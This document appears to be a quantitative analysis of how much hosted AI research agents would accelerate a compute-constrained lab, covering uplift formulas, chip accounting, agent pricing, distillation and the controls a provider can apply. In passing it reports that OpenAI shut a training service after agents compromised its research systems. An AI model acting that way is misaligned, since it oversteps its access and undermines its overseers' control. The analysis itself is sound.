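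The interviews offer some support for this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes another who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." More experiments need more chip time unless each one gets smaller. These remarks show that staff wanted compute, but they don't show how much staff got.

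### How well the assumptions hold up

The weakest assumption is that extra compute has a constant marginal cost, meaning that the next chip costs the lab no more than the last. A lab can buy or rent more chips, or take them from training or paying customers, but each source gets more expensive as the lab draws on it. If Anthropic resembles OpenAI in 2024, where final training runs took under a tenth of R&D compute, canceling all of them would increase the compute for other R&D by at most about 11%. A larger increase would have to come from customers or new chips.

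According to Barlark, Tadepalli accepts that the cost probably rises, and calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if marginal cost goes up about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute. That sounds like a comfortable margin, but the threshold concerns the gain that labor and compute produce together. The claim that AI accounts for less than half of the whole acceleration is much more fragile. If other causes keep their 20%, the same formula gives these shares:

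| Rise in marginal cost with each doubling of compute | AI labor | Added compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 36% |
| 15% | 50% | 30% |
| 41% | 56% | 24% |
| 100% | 62% | 18% |

A rise of 15% per doubling is enough to bring AI's share back to half. If labor and compute are complements, the lab increases compute more nearly in proportion to labor, even when compute gets expensive, so the shares move part of the way back toward Tadepalli's.

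The other difficulty is how quickly a lab can adjust its compute. Tadepalli argues that labs review their compute allocation constantly, and that AI could account for 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. The arithmetic is correct, again counting only labor and compute. But Anthropic may not have had a year. METR thought other factors mattered a lot in late 2025, and in one scenario that Lifland and colleagues modeled, AI speeds up progress only 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. In that case, most of the reason to add compute had existed for less than six months. A lab can move chips between teams in a week, but building new data centers takes much longer.

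Different exponents could move the result in the other direction. With Ho and Whitfill's exponent of 0.67 for compute, AI labor would account for 26% of the acceleration and compute for 54%. Labor would need a weight far above 0.55 to restore METR's 80%, but it is unlikely to have nearly all the weight at labs that spend more on R&D compute than on staff.

A record of Anthropic's experiment compute over time would settle the matter. Compute was already growing before progress sped up, so only growth above the earlier trend can explain the speedup. Kwa puts the current growth rate at about threefold a year. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how Anthropic allocates its compute, which can't show a change in trend.

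Tadepalli has identified a gap in the case for 80%, and it would be surprising if Anthropic had added no compute in response to better agents. The 36% figure assumes a lab that could get chips cheaply and quickly, so with those exponents the true figure is probably lower.

### What a lab with fixed compute could expect

Nobody knows how much compute Anthropic added, so it is safest to work out both extremes for the lab in the earlier example, which has a tenth of the provider's compute per researcher. Here Anthropic is the provider, with a compute share of 0.4.

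The calculation starts from the 1.7-fold pace that METR's figures imply. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, Anthropic's research output rose 2.05-fold. If experiment compute rose in step with labor, both rose 2.05-fold, whatever the value of ρ. If compute stayed on its old trend, the whole gain came from labor and m must have been higher, at about 3.8 with ρ at −0.4, 3.5 at −0.2 and 3.3 at 0. The table shows the uplift the poorer lab would get from the same agents without more chips.

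| ρ | If Anthropic added compute in step | If Anthropic added none |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| −0.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

With the middle value of ρ, the agents would make the poorer lab's research 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, compared with 2.05 times at Anthropic. They would therefore be useful to a lab short of chips even if Tadepalli is entirely right. If he is wrong, the lab still gains less than Anthropic did, unless σ is 1.

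The uncertainty in METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's pace rose has a larger effect. METR's team would not have been surprised by a rise of only 1.3-fold or by a threefold one. At the middle value of ρ, the range would be 1.2 to 1.3 in the first case and 1.7 to 2.6 in the second.

Data from one lab can't narrow the range for ρ, either. An assessor would need to compare the same agents' results in labs with different amounts of compute. At Anthropic, agents, staff and chips increased together, so a high ρ with little added compute and a low ρ with a lot of it could produce the same record. The calculation also leaves out any rise in e, the experiments-per-chip multiplier, so the lab with less compute might do better than the table shows.

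Other differences would lower the recipient's gain. Anthropic's researchers use models before the public can, and a recipient might get a weaker version or one that refuses some research tasks. Organizations also differ in how well they use the same tools. Greenblatt guessed in April that Anthropic was getting a larger speedup than OpenAI, partly because it had adapted its work better. A new recipient would also need time to adapt its work.

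But Anthropic's own agents took compute away from its experiments, a loss that a recipient would avoid if its agents ran on the provider's chips. METR's estimate already reflects that loss.

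## What changes when the provider runs the agents

A lab that runs its own research agents has to divide its chips between the agents and the experiments they propose. If a provider hosts the agents, they run on the provider's chips, so the lab pays the provider and keeps its own chips for experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* adds the labor of people and agents together, in a formula that simplifies to

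L = H + aI

H is human labor, I is the number of chips running agents, and a is the labor each chip supplies. Better algorithms raise a because the same chip can run more agents.

### A lab where agents do all the work

Suppose H is zero, the lab has C chips in total, and the compute exponent is 0.45, as in Redwood Research's Cobb-Douglas formula.

1. Research output is F = K^0.45 × (aI)^0.55, and K + I = C.
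2. Output is highest when moving one more chip from agents to experiments would make no difference, which happens when 0.45/K = 0.55/I.
3. So the lab gives 45% of its chips to experiments and 55% to agents.
4. Now the same agents move to the provider's chips. Labor stays the same, and experiment compute rises from 0.45C to C, or 2.22-fold.
5. Output rises by a factor of 2.22^0.45, which is about 1.43.

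The a cancels out, so in this case the gain doesn't depend on how good the agents are or how many chips the lab has. It doesn't depend much on the exponent either. For an exponent α, the gain is (1/α)^α, which is never above 1.45 and is still 1.31 at Ho and Whitfill's exponent of 0.67.

The factor of 1.43 comes from comparing hosted agents with the same agents run on the lab's own chips. The uplift formula already holds K constant, so it applies to hosted agents without adjustment. Multiplying its result by 1.43 would count the same chips twice.

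### When people still do part of the work

If people supply some of the labor, the lab needs fewer chips for agents, so hosting frees fewer chips. If q is the agents' share of all labor, the best split is I/K = (0.55/0.45) × q, and hosting multiplies output by (1 + 1.22q)^0.45. Given a value for the labor multiplier m, an assessor can calculate q = 1 − 1/m.

| Labor multiplier, m | Agents' share of labor | Chips left for experiments if self-hosted | Uplift over people alone, self-hosted | Uplift over people alone, hosted | Gain from hosting | Gain from hosting, σ = 0.7 |
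|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 25% | 77% | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 50% | 62% | 1.18 | 1.46 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 75% | 52% | 1.60 | 2.14 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 90% | 48% | 2.54 | 3.55 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| People do nothing | 100% | 45% | | | 1.43 | 1.39 |

When people do most of the work, a lab gains less from having the provider run its agents, but that gain is a larger share of the total benefit. A lab whose agents double its labor gets 18% more research if they run on its own chips and 46% more if they run on the provider's. If the agents add only a third to its labor, the gains are 4% and 17%. Using the provider's chips therefore accounts for about 60% of the benefit in the first case and about three quarters in the second.

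The last column assumes that labor and compute are complements, with the compute share still at 0.45 when the lab runs its own agents. The figures barely change, because hosting multiplies experiment compute by at most 2.2, and the elasticity of substitution matters little over such a short range.

A σ below 1 does matter in two other ways. If agents need only a tenth as much compute to run, a self-hosting lab staffed by agents shifts chips toward experiments until they have 62% of the total, and the gain from hosting drops from 1.39 to 1.33. The gain is also smaller for a lab that is already short of compute, because it would use few of its chips to run agents. The lab in the earlier example, with a tenth of the provider's compute per researcher and a ρ of −0.4, had an uplift of 1.5 from hosted agents that quadrupled its labor. If it ran those agents itself, and quadrupling its labor was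 its best choice, it would give up 19% of its chips and its uplift would be 1.3.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, q, the share of labor that agents supply, would be 76%. An agent's day is probably worth a good deal less, because more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November agents could finish 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

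Greenblatt estimates m at 1.55 and Kwa estimates it at 2.5, which imply that agents supply 35% and 60% of labor, respectively. With those shares, hosting would raise output by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.3.

### More agents than the lab could run itself

A lab that uses hosted agents can run more of them than its own chips could support. If the lab staffed entirely by agents moves them to the provider and doubles their number, its output is 2.1 times the self-hosted level, whether σ is 1 or 0.7. If it buys ten times as many agents, output is 5.1 times the self-hosted level when σ is 1 and 4.5 times when σ is 0.7. The number of agents the lab buys therefore matters more than the chips that hosting frees.

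Ten times the agents probably won't supply ten times the labor. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that only a finite number of researchers can work usefully in parallel, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones and someone has to divide up the work and combine the results. Agents are easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code, logs and context directly. But copies of one model also share its biases, so a thousand of them may propose much the same experiments. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and seeing at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate work. Until someone runs that test, estimates of what a recipient gains should count ten times the agents as less than ten times the labor.

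Anthropic also sells a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price per token. This helps with work that has to be done in sequence, but it doesn't shorten the time an experiment takes to run.

### Why the gain depends on a shortage of chips

The calculation assumes that the lab can't buy more chips. If it could buy as many as it wanted at the going price, it would pay for the agents' chips either way, directly or through the provider's fee, and hosting would be worth only the difference in price and quality. A lab that has money but can't get chips, because of export controls or a long waiting list, can use hosted agents to get around the limit, since they run on the provider's chips.

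This also applies to agents that do no AI research. Suppose a recipient uses half of its chips for experiments and the other half to run chatbots and office software for its customers. If it switches those customers to the provider's model, it can double its experiment compute, and with an exponent of 0.45 its research output rises 1.37-fold. A provider that allows hospitals and schools to use its model but blocks research may therefore still speed up the recipient's research. The size of the effect depends on whether those users had been running models on domestic chips, and whether the owners of those chips would give them to an AI lab.

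OpenAI's experience shows how readily a lab can move compute between uses. On August 7, it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop. Chips are easy to reassign within one company, so this case probably overstates how quickly a whole country would do the same.

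### What an agent costs

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable model on general sale, at $8 per million tokens (word-pieces) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same prices for OpenAI's competing model.

An agent works in many small steps, and at each one the model rereads everything so far. Anthropic stores a processed copy of that history and charges only $0.20 per million tokens to reread it. It also charges $0.08 for each hour it runs an agent's session.

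At these prices, the text written by an agent that works all year without a break would cost about $124,000. This assumes the speed given in TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*, 98 tokens a second, which comes to 3.1 billion tokens a year. The agent's rereading costs extra. In *Two Meters*, the developer paddo (2026) priced ten days of agent work, about 8,000 steps, and found that rereading made up 67% of the cost when it was five times as expensive as it is now. At today's prices it would make up about a third, which brings the yearly total to roughly $190,000. The total would be higher with the cost of new text that the agent reads, and lower if the agent paused while waiting for tests to finish.

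Lighter use costs far less. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.58. Running such sessions around the clock for a year would cost about $5,000. But the agent averages only four tokens a second, so it spends most of the hour waiting.

OpenAI's figures suggest that serious research use costs at least as much as the higher estimate. In mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The average was therefore at least $940, since a tenth of the researchers used at least $7,000 and the next 40% at least $600. Dividing by 3.1 agent-days gives at least $300 for eight hours of agent work, or about $38 an hour. This assumes that the spending and running-time data cover the same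 people.

The next table compares these costs with a researcher's. It assumes that a researcher costs $500,000 a year, a round number for a well-paid specialist, and that a chip rents for $2 an hour, close to the price used for the Muon runs.

| | Cost per year | Chips the same money would rent for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in light sessions, Opus 5.5 | $5,000 | 0.3 |
| Agent writing nonstop, Fable 5.2 | $190,000 | 11 |
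| Agent working nonstop at OpenAI's average rate | at least $330,000 | at least 19 |
| Researcher | $500,000 | 29 |

The agents in the table work 8,760 hours a year and the researcher about 2,000. Fable 5.2 costs about $21 an hour and the researcher $250, so the agent is cheaper for any task it can do at least a tenth as fast as the researcher. The low hourly rate doesn't help with work that agents do badly.

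Agent bills can still exceed salaries, because one person can direct many agents. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, mentions heavy users with monthly bills above $150,000. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds such fast growth that the August figures are probably far too low by now.

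Token prices also don't reliably predict the cost of a finished task. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares average costs on a test of real programming tasks. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at one setting and $44.70 at its most thorough setting. Opus 5.5, at half the token price, cost $12.82 per task for nearly the same score as the cheaper Fable run. A recipient that can wait may pay less than the list price. OpenAI takes 30% off requests if it can take up to two hours to finish them, and 40% off if it can take up to eight. Agents waiting for an overnight training run would lose little by accepting the delay.

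An assessor can use these costs to estimate the gain from hosting without assuming that a lab divides its chips perfectly. A lab with 200 researchers might spend $110 million a year on experiments and other research computing, which is what MiniMax spent outside final training. If each researcher used $600 of agents a day for 250 days a year, the agents would cost $30 million. Running them on the lab's own chips at the same cost would take 27% of that compute, so moving them to the provider would raise research output by a factor of about 1.15. At OpenAI's average of at least $940 a day per researcher, the agents would take 43% and the factor would be about 1.3.

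List prices include the provider's profit, so an estimate based on them may overstate how many chips the agents occupy. But a small lab would probably need more chips than the provider for the same work, because a large model takes up many chips even when few people are using it. The provider shares those chips among millions of customers.

### Other compute that comes with access

Some of the services sold with access to a model also supply compute for experiments.

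When a provider runs the agents, the computer it most often gives them is a code-execution environment, a small machine on the provider's side where the agent can run the code it writes. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for one after 1,550 free hours a month. That is a fortieth of the price of renting an AI chip, so these machines can't include much of one. They are fine for finding bugs, preparing data and perhaps training toy models, but they won't replace the computers a lab uses for its experiments.

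Some providers also offer fine-tuning, in which a lab sends in training examples and the provider uses its own chips to train a customized version of its model on them. A lab could use this to test which data improves a model, though only with the training methods the provider offers. According to TrustList, OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-6.2 Astra, so labs can't do this with every frontier model.

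A provider could also let agents start training runs on its chips. METR did something similar in its NanoGPT trial, where each agent's $10,000 budget would have paid for about ten runs of the size Moonshot used to test its weight-decay fix. If such an allowance added 25% to the experiment compute of the poorer lab in the earlier example, its uplift would rise from 1.5 to 1.8. Access on these terms is partly a transfer of chips, and an assessor should add the allowance to K. (A recipient may also be able to rent chips abroad, with or without an agreement.)

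Some experiments consist of running a model rather than training one. For example, a lab that wants to improve its scaffolding has to run the model on many test tasks. Labs also use models to write synthetic training text and to grade other models' answers. A recipient can do all of this through ordinary requests to the provider's model instead of using its own chips.

### Distillation as saved compute

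The provider's answers can be worth more to a recipient than the compute that produced them. The recipient can use them for distillation, in which its own model (the student) is trained on the answers of the provider's model (the teacher). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query many times.

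*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A later project at the same university, with the food-delivery company Meituan, used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of agents and trained a smaller model to organize such teams. So student models can learn to direct agents in addition to answering questions.

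Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, but didn't give a price. As a rough estimate, if each answer had 2,000 tokens, generating them all would cost about $1 million at Fable 5.2's current rate, less than 1% of what MiniMax spent on research computing outside final training. The answers are cheap because the provider has already paid for the experiments and training that made them good, and the recipient avoids part of that cost.

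According to AsiaOne's report, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, since the student model must already be capable before the leading model's answers are much use. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

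The US government considers distilling American models a serious threat to its chip controls. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers elsewhere also use it, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing ones. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when the two governments met in July.

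A US official familiar with those talks told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up as much as they have. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed and called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The second view fits the public record better. DeepSeek-V3's low training cost came mainly from its design, which can't be explained by copying another model's answers. Copied answers may help explain why the model scored as well as it did, so the record doesn't show that distillation was unimportant. The documents Reuters found show that distillation is widespread, but not how much of the gap it closed. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the teacher's answers, and a company accused of copying has little reason to publish the result.

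Distillation doesn't belong in U, because it improves the recipient's models without increasing its research output. The separate estimate for distillation should cover how much and how soon those models would improve, and allow for smaller gains as the student model approaches the teacher. If the recipient then uses the improved student as its own research agent, the gain in labor belongs in m.

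### What the provider can see and limit

When the provider runs the agents, every request and reply passes through its machines, so the provider can count the tokens a recipient uses and the agents the recipient has working at once. If the recipient ran the agents itself, an outsider would have to guess both numbers.

The provider can also find out what the agents are doing, if its contract allows it to read their work. OpenAI has tried this on its own staff, using a list of research activities developed by Epoch AI to sort its agents' output into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Output rose in every phase between January and August, and monitoring of training runs was among the activities that rose notably. A provider could use the same method to tell whether a recipient's agents were fixing a payroll system or preparing a large training run.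 An agent that monitors a run has to read its logs, which often show how many chips the run uses and how large the model is. Agents are good at this job, with a 79% success rate at OpenAI according to Udinmwen, so a recipient has a reason to give it to them.

The provider has several means of control, and companies already use versions of most of them.

| Control | What it limits | Existing example |
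|---|---|---|
| Caps on requests | Amount of labor | Anthropic's usage tiers, with higher limits by arrangement |
| Choice of model and safeguards | Quality of labor, and the tasks it covers | Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, which only vetted users can get |
| Choice of features | Compute supplied along with the labor | No fine-tuning for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Shutdown | Everything | OpenAI's temporary closure of a service used in training, after agents compromised its research systems |

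OpenAI closed that service to its own researchers on July 20 and later reopened it with tighter restrictions. A provider could cut off a recipient just as abruptly.

The provider sees only part of the recipient's research, though. It can't observe the recipient's chips, so it misses any experiment that people start themselves or that other agents run. A recipient can break a research project into pieces that look like ordinary programming, spread them over many accounts, and give the most revealing parts to an open-weight model on its own machines. Distillation is also hard to recognize from a single request, because a question asked to collect training data can look the same as one from a student who wants the answer. The provider has a better chance of noticing it from the number of requests and how similar they are.

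The provider may not hold all of the records. Anthropic also sells its models through other companies' cloud platforms, so a recipient could be a customer of one of those companies and not of Anthropic. Anyone counting a recipient's total use would have to add up its use through all of these channels.

Close monitoring may also reduce how much the recipient uses the agents. A lab that knows a rival can read its code and results will probably keep its best ideas away from hosted agents, or insist on privacy terms that prevent this. In the first case, the agents help its research less than the formula predicts. In the second, the provider can count tokens but can't see what they are used for.

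## How to estimate a particular recipient's gain

With the experiments-per-chip multiplier e included, the uplift formula is

U = [s·e^ρ + (1−s)·m^ρ]^(1/ρ)

An assessor can fill it in for a real lab as follows.

1. Count the computing power the recipient can use, including what it rents.
2. Subtract what serves customers and what goes into final training runs. The rest is roughly its experiment compute.
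3. Divide by the number of research staff.
4. Do the same for the provider over the same period, and divide the provider's figure by the recipient's. The result is the recipient's shortage. A lab with a tenth of the provider's compute per researcher has a tenfold shortage.
5. Choose ρ and the provider's compute share. Multiply the odds of that share by the shortage raised to the power −ρ, which gives the odds of the recipient's s.
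6. Choose m and e, counting only what the deal adds to the agents the recipient already has.
7. Calculate U. Then put the same m and e into the formula for the provider, and check the result against the provider's own record.

The first four steps take the most work. With today's agents, though, the uplift depends less on them than on m and e.

### Counting usable chips

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates in this unit for December 2025.

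| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use, because they also need chips for cloud customers and recommendation systems. As a first guess, Epoch AI assumes that each lab gets about half of its parent's compute. Counting all the parent's chips could therefore give twice the true figure for a lab within a large technology company. The estimate should also exclude chips leased to others, such as the capacity SpaceX now rents to Anthropic and Google.

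Measuring compute in H100-equivalents can overstate how much a recipient with export-grade hardware can use. Denain and Wu point out that the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips, so they assume that labs get less of the H800's rated speed in practice.

When nobody has counted a lab's chips, its financial records are the next best way to estimate its compute. MiniMax rents all its research compute, so the $141 million it reported covers everything. Z.ai's $216 million is a minimum because it includes only fees to outside services, and Z.ai also uses some hardware of its own. At $2 per chip per hour, MiniMax's spending would rent about 8,000 chips for a year. At the $1.50 to $3 that Denain and Wu consider plausible, it would rent between 5,400 and 10,700.

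### Taking out customers and final training

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Two spending figures fit that estimate. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts the 2025 budget at around $17 billion. Epoch AI separately cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, or about half of that budget.

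Epoch AI uses press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, a 60:40 split. Anthropic's share-sale filing shows compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of it went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). If everything not spent on serving customers went to R&D, then R&D spending was about $6 billion in those six months.

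The next table subtracts final training, on the assumption that the American labs still spend about a tenth of their R&D compute on it, as OpenAI did in 2024.

| Lab | Period | R&D compute | Left after final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $9 billion | about $8.1 billion |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | about $3.7 billion |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | about $6 billion | about $5.4 billion |
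| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | at least $216 million | at least $190 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $110 million |

Anthropic also published figures on its compute allocation in September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, explains that they give the share of R&D compute that went to safety research in the week of July 13–20. That share was about 6%, or 12% if only research done with AI counts. Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and compute for its safety filters. The figures don't show how Anthropic split its compute among customers, training and experiments. Because a narrower definition of research doubled the share, an assessor who asks a recipient for its allocation should settle the definitions first, and ask for more than one week of data.

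Only part of the compute left after these subtractions goes to experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading lab in 2027 will use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating synthetic training data, and 5–10% for running research agents. By those figures, experiments get a little over half of the remainder. If that share is the same at both labs, the error from counting the whole remainder as experiment compute cancels out when the assessor compares them, but not if the recipient gets much of its training data by distilling someone else's model.

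Comparing figures from different dates causes a larger error. The budget MiniMax had left after final training would have rented about 6,200 chips on average. OpenAI ended 2025 with around 790,000 H100-equivalents for the same purposes, or 127 times as many. But OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled that year, and the ratio was probably about 45 over the same twelve months as MiniMax's figures. Anthropic's numbers go out of date just as fast. Epoch AI's Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half.

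The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai stop in 2025. Comparing them with Anthropic's 2026 spending could make both companies look much shorter of compute than they are, so an assessment needs newer figures from the recipient.

### Dividing by research staff

Comparing total compute overstates a small lab's shortage, because fewer researchers share the small lab's compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Excluding final training, Anthropic had about 34 times as much R&D compute as MiniMax. Per researcher, Anthropic had about ten times as much if MiniMax had about 30% as many researchers, and 3.4 times as much if MiniMax had 10% as many.

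Labs seldom publish how many researchers they have. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts Anthropic's staff at roughly 5,000 in June 2026, including people in sales, legal and operations. Suppose the recipient has 200 researchers and spends $110 million a year on R&D compute outside final training, or $550,000 per researcher. At its spending rate from the first half of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $10.8 billion a year for the same purposes. How short of compute the recipient's researchers are relative to Anthropic's therefore depends on how many of the 5,000 do research.

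| Researchers at Anthropic | R&D compute per researcher | Recipient's shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $2.2 million | 4-fold |
| 2,500 | $4.3 million | 8-fold |
| 1,000 | $10.8 million | 20-fold |

A tenfold shortage is therefore a reasonable example, but it isn't a measurement of any particular company. If the recipient pays more for each chip than the provider does, because it buys through middlemen or can get only inferior hardware, its real shortage is worse than its spending suggests.

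### What labs say about their own shortages

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why Claude's users kept running into capacity limits. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic CEO*, the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth, grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, and couldn't add compute fast enough. But less than a third of its compute went to customers in the first half of the year, so they faced a real shortage partly because of how much compute Anthropic chose to use for R&D. Their shortage is therefore little evidence of whether the company's researchers had enough chips. Amodei's explanation also publicized enormous demand shortly before Anthropic filed to sell shares.

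A recipient negotiating for access has a reason to exaggerate its shortage of compute, because a greater shortage lowers its estimated uplift and so strengthens its case for generous terms. The same lab may tell investors that it has plenty of chips, so it's worth comparing what it tells each audience.

A lab's actions are better evidence. A lab that leases chips to others isn't desperate for them, while one that pays well above the market price probably is. Electricity contracts and cloud invoices are hard to fake. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That applies best to a lab's total compute, because an outsider who can confirm that a data center draws 20 megawatts can't tell from the meter whether the chips are running experiments or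 serving customers.

### Counting only what the deal adds

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. When used with the range for e estimated earlier, m should cover only the engineering.

Both numbers also have to be measured against what the recipient could do without the deal. Suppose the provider's agents would quadruple the recipient's labor, but an open-weight model on the recipient's own machines already doubles it. With a tenfold shortage, ρ at −0.2 and no change in e, quadrupling the labor makes research 1.87 times as fast as with people alone, and doubling it makes research 1.38 times as fast. The deal therefore adds 35% to the recipient's research speed, instead of 87%. It adds 22% if ρ is −0.4 and 52% if ρ is 0. The hosted agents would also free the chips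 that run the recipient's own model, which raises the gain somewhat. If open-weight models improve during the agreement, the deal adds less, unless the provider's agents improve as quickly.

Anthropic's September figures provide a rough check on m. The company sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its July records and had Claude judge how much of each kind of work AI was doing. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. People were still involved in every kind of work. If we treat the 26% as fully automated and assume Claude didn't help with the rest, the task formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* limits m to about 2.2. Since Claude helped with most of the rest too, the true m could be higher, and 2.5 to 4 looks plausible. These estimates depend on how accurately Claude judged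 its own contribution.

### A worked case

Take the lab from the earlier example, with a tenth of the provider's compute per researcher and access to agents that quadruple its labor, and assume that it has no useful agents of its own. With ρ at −0.4, its s is 0.63 and its uplift is about 1.5 if the agents don't change what each chip yields. If they raise the yield by half, the compute term is 1.5^(−0.4), or 0.850, and the uplift becomes

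U = [0.63 × 0.850 + 0.37 × 0.574]^(−2.5) ≈ 2.1

The table repeats the calculation for the middle and high elasticities and adds the provider's own uplift from the same agents.

| | ρ | Recipient's s | Recipient, e = 1 | Recipient, e = 1.5 | Provider, e = 1 | Provider, e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.4 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Middle | −0.2 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
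| High | 0 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The last column is for step 7. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration implied that AI raised the company's research output about 2.05-fold, but the formula gives 2.6 with m at 4 and e at 1.5. The higher figure is within METR's wide margin of error, but the gap suggests that the two values together are too high for the agents of October 2026. Combining an e of 1.5 with the m of about 3.5 calculated earlier from METR's figures also counts some of the gain twice, because that m treats everything the agents did for Anthropic as labor, including any better use of chips.

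Fitting both to the provider's record avoids this. If e is 1.5 and ρ is −0.2, and Anthropic's experiment compute stayed on its old trend, m has to be about 2.6 to produce a 2.05-fold rise. The recipient's uplift from those agents is then 1.9. With e at 1 and m at 3.5, it is 1.8. The two results are close because a higher e requires a lower m to match the record, so fitting to the record removes much of the uncertainty about how to divide the gain between e and m. For a recipient with no agents of its own, a central estimate of 1.9 is therefore better supported than 2.4. It would fall to about 1.4 if Anthropic had increased its experiment compute in step with labor.

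### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time from the middle case, with m at 4, e at 1.5 and an uplift of 2.4, shows which inputs deserve the most effort.

| Input | Range | Resulting uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Labor multiplier, m | 1.55 to 12 | 1.5 to 3.7 |
| Experiments-per-chip multiplier, e | 1.1 to 3 | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Provider's compute share | 0.67 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.6 |
| Substitution parameter, ρ | −0.4 to 0 | 2.1 to 2.7 |
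| Shortage | 40-fold to none | 2.2 to 2.6 |

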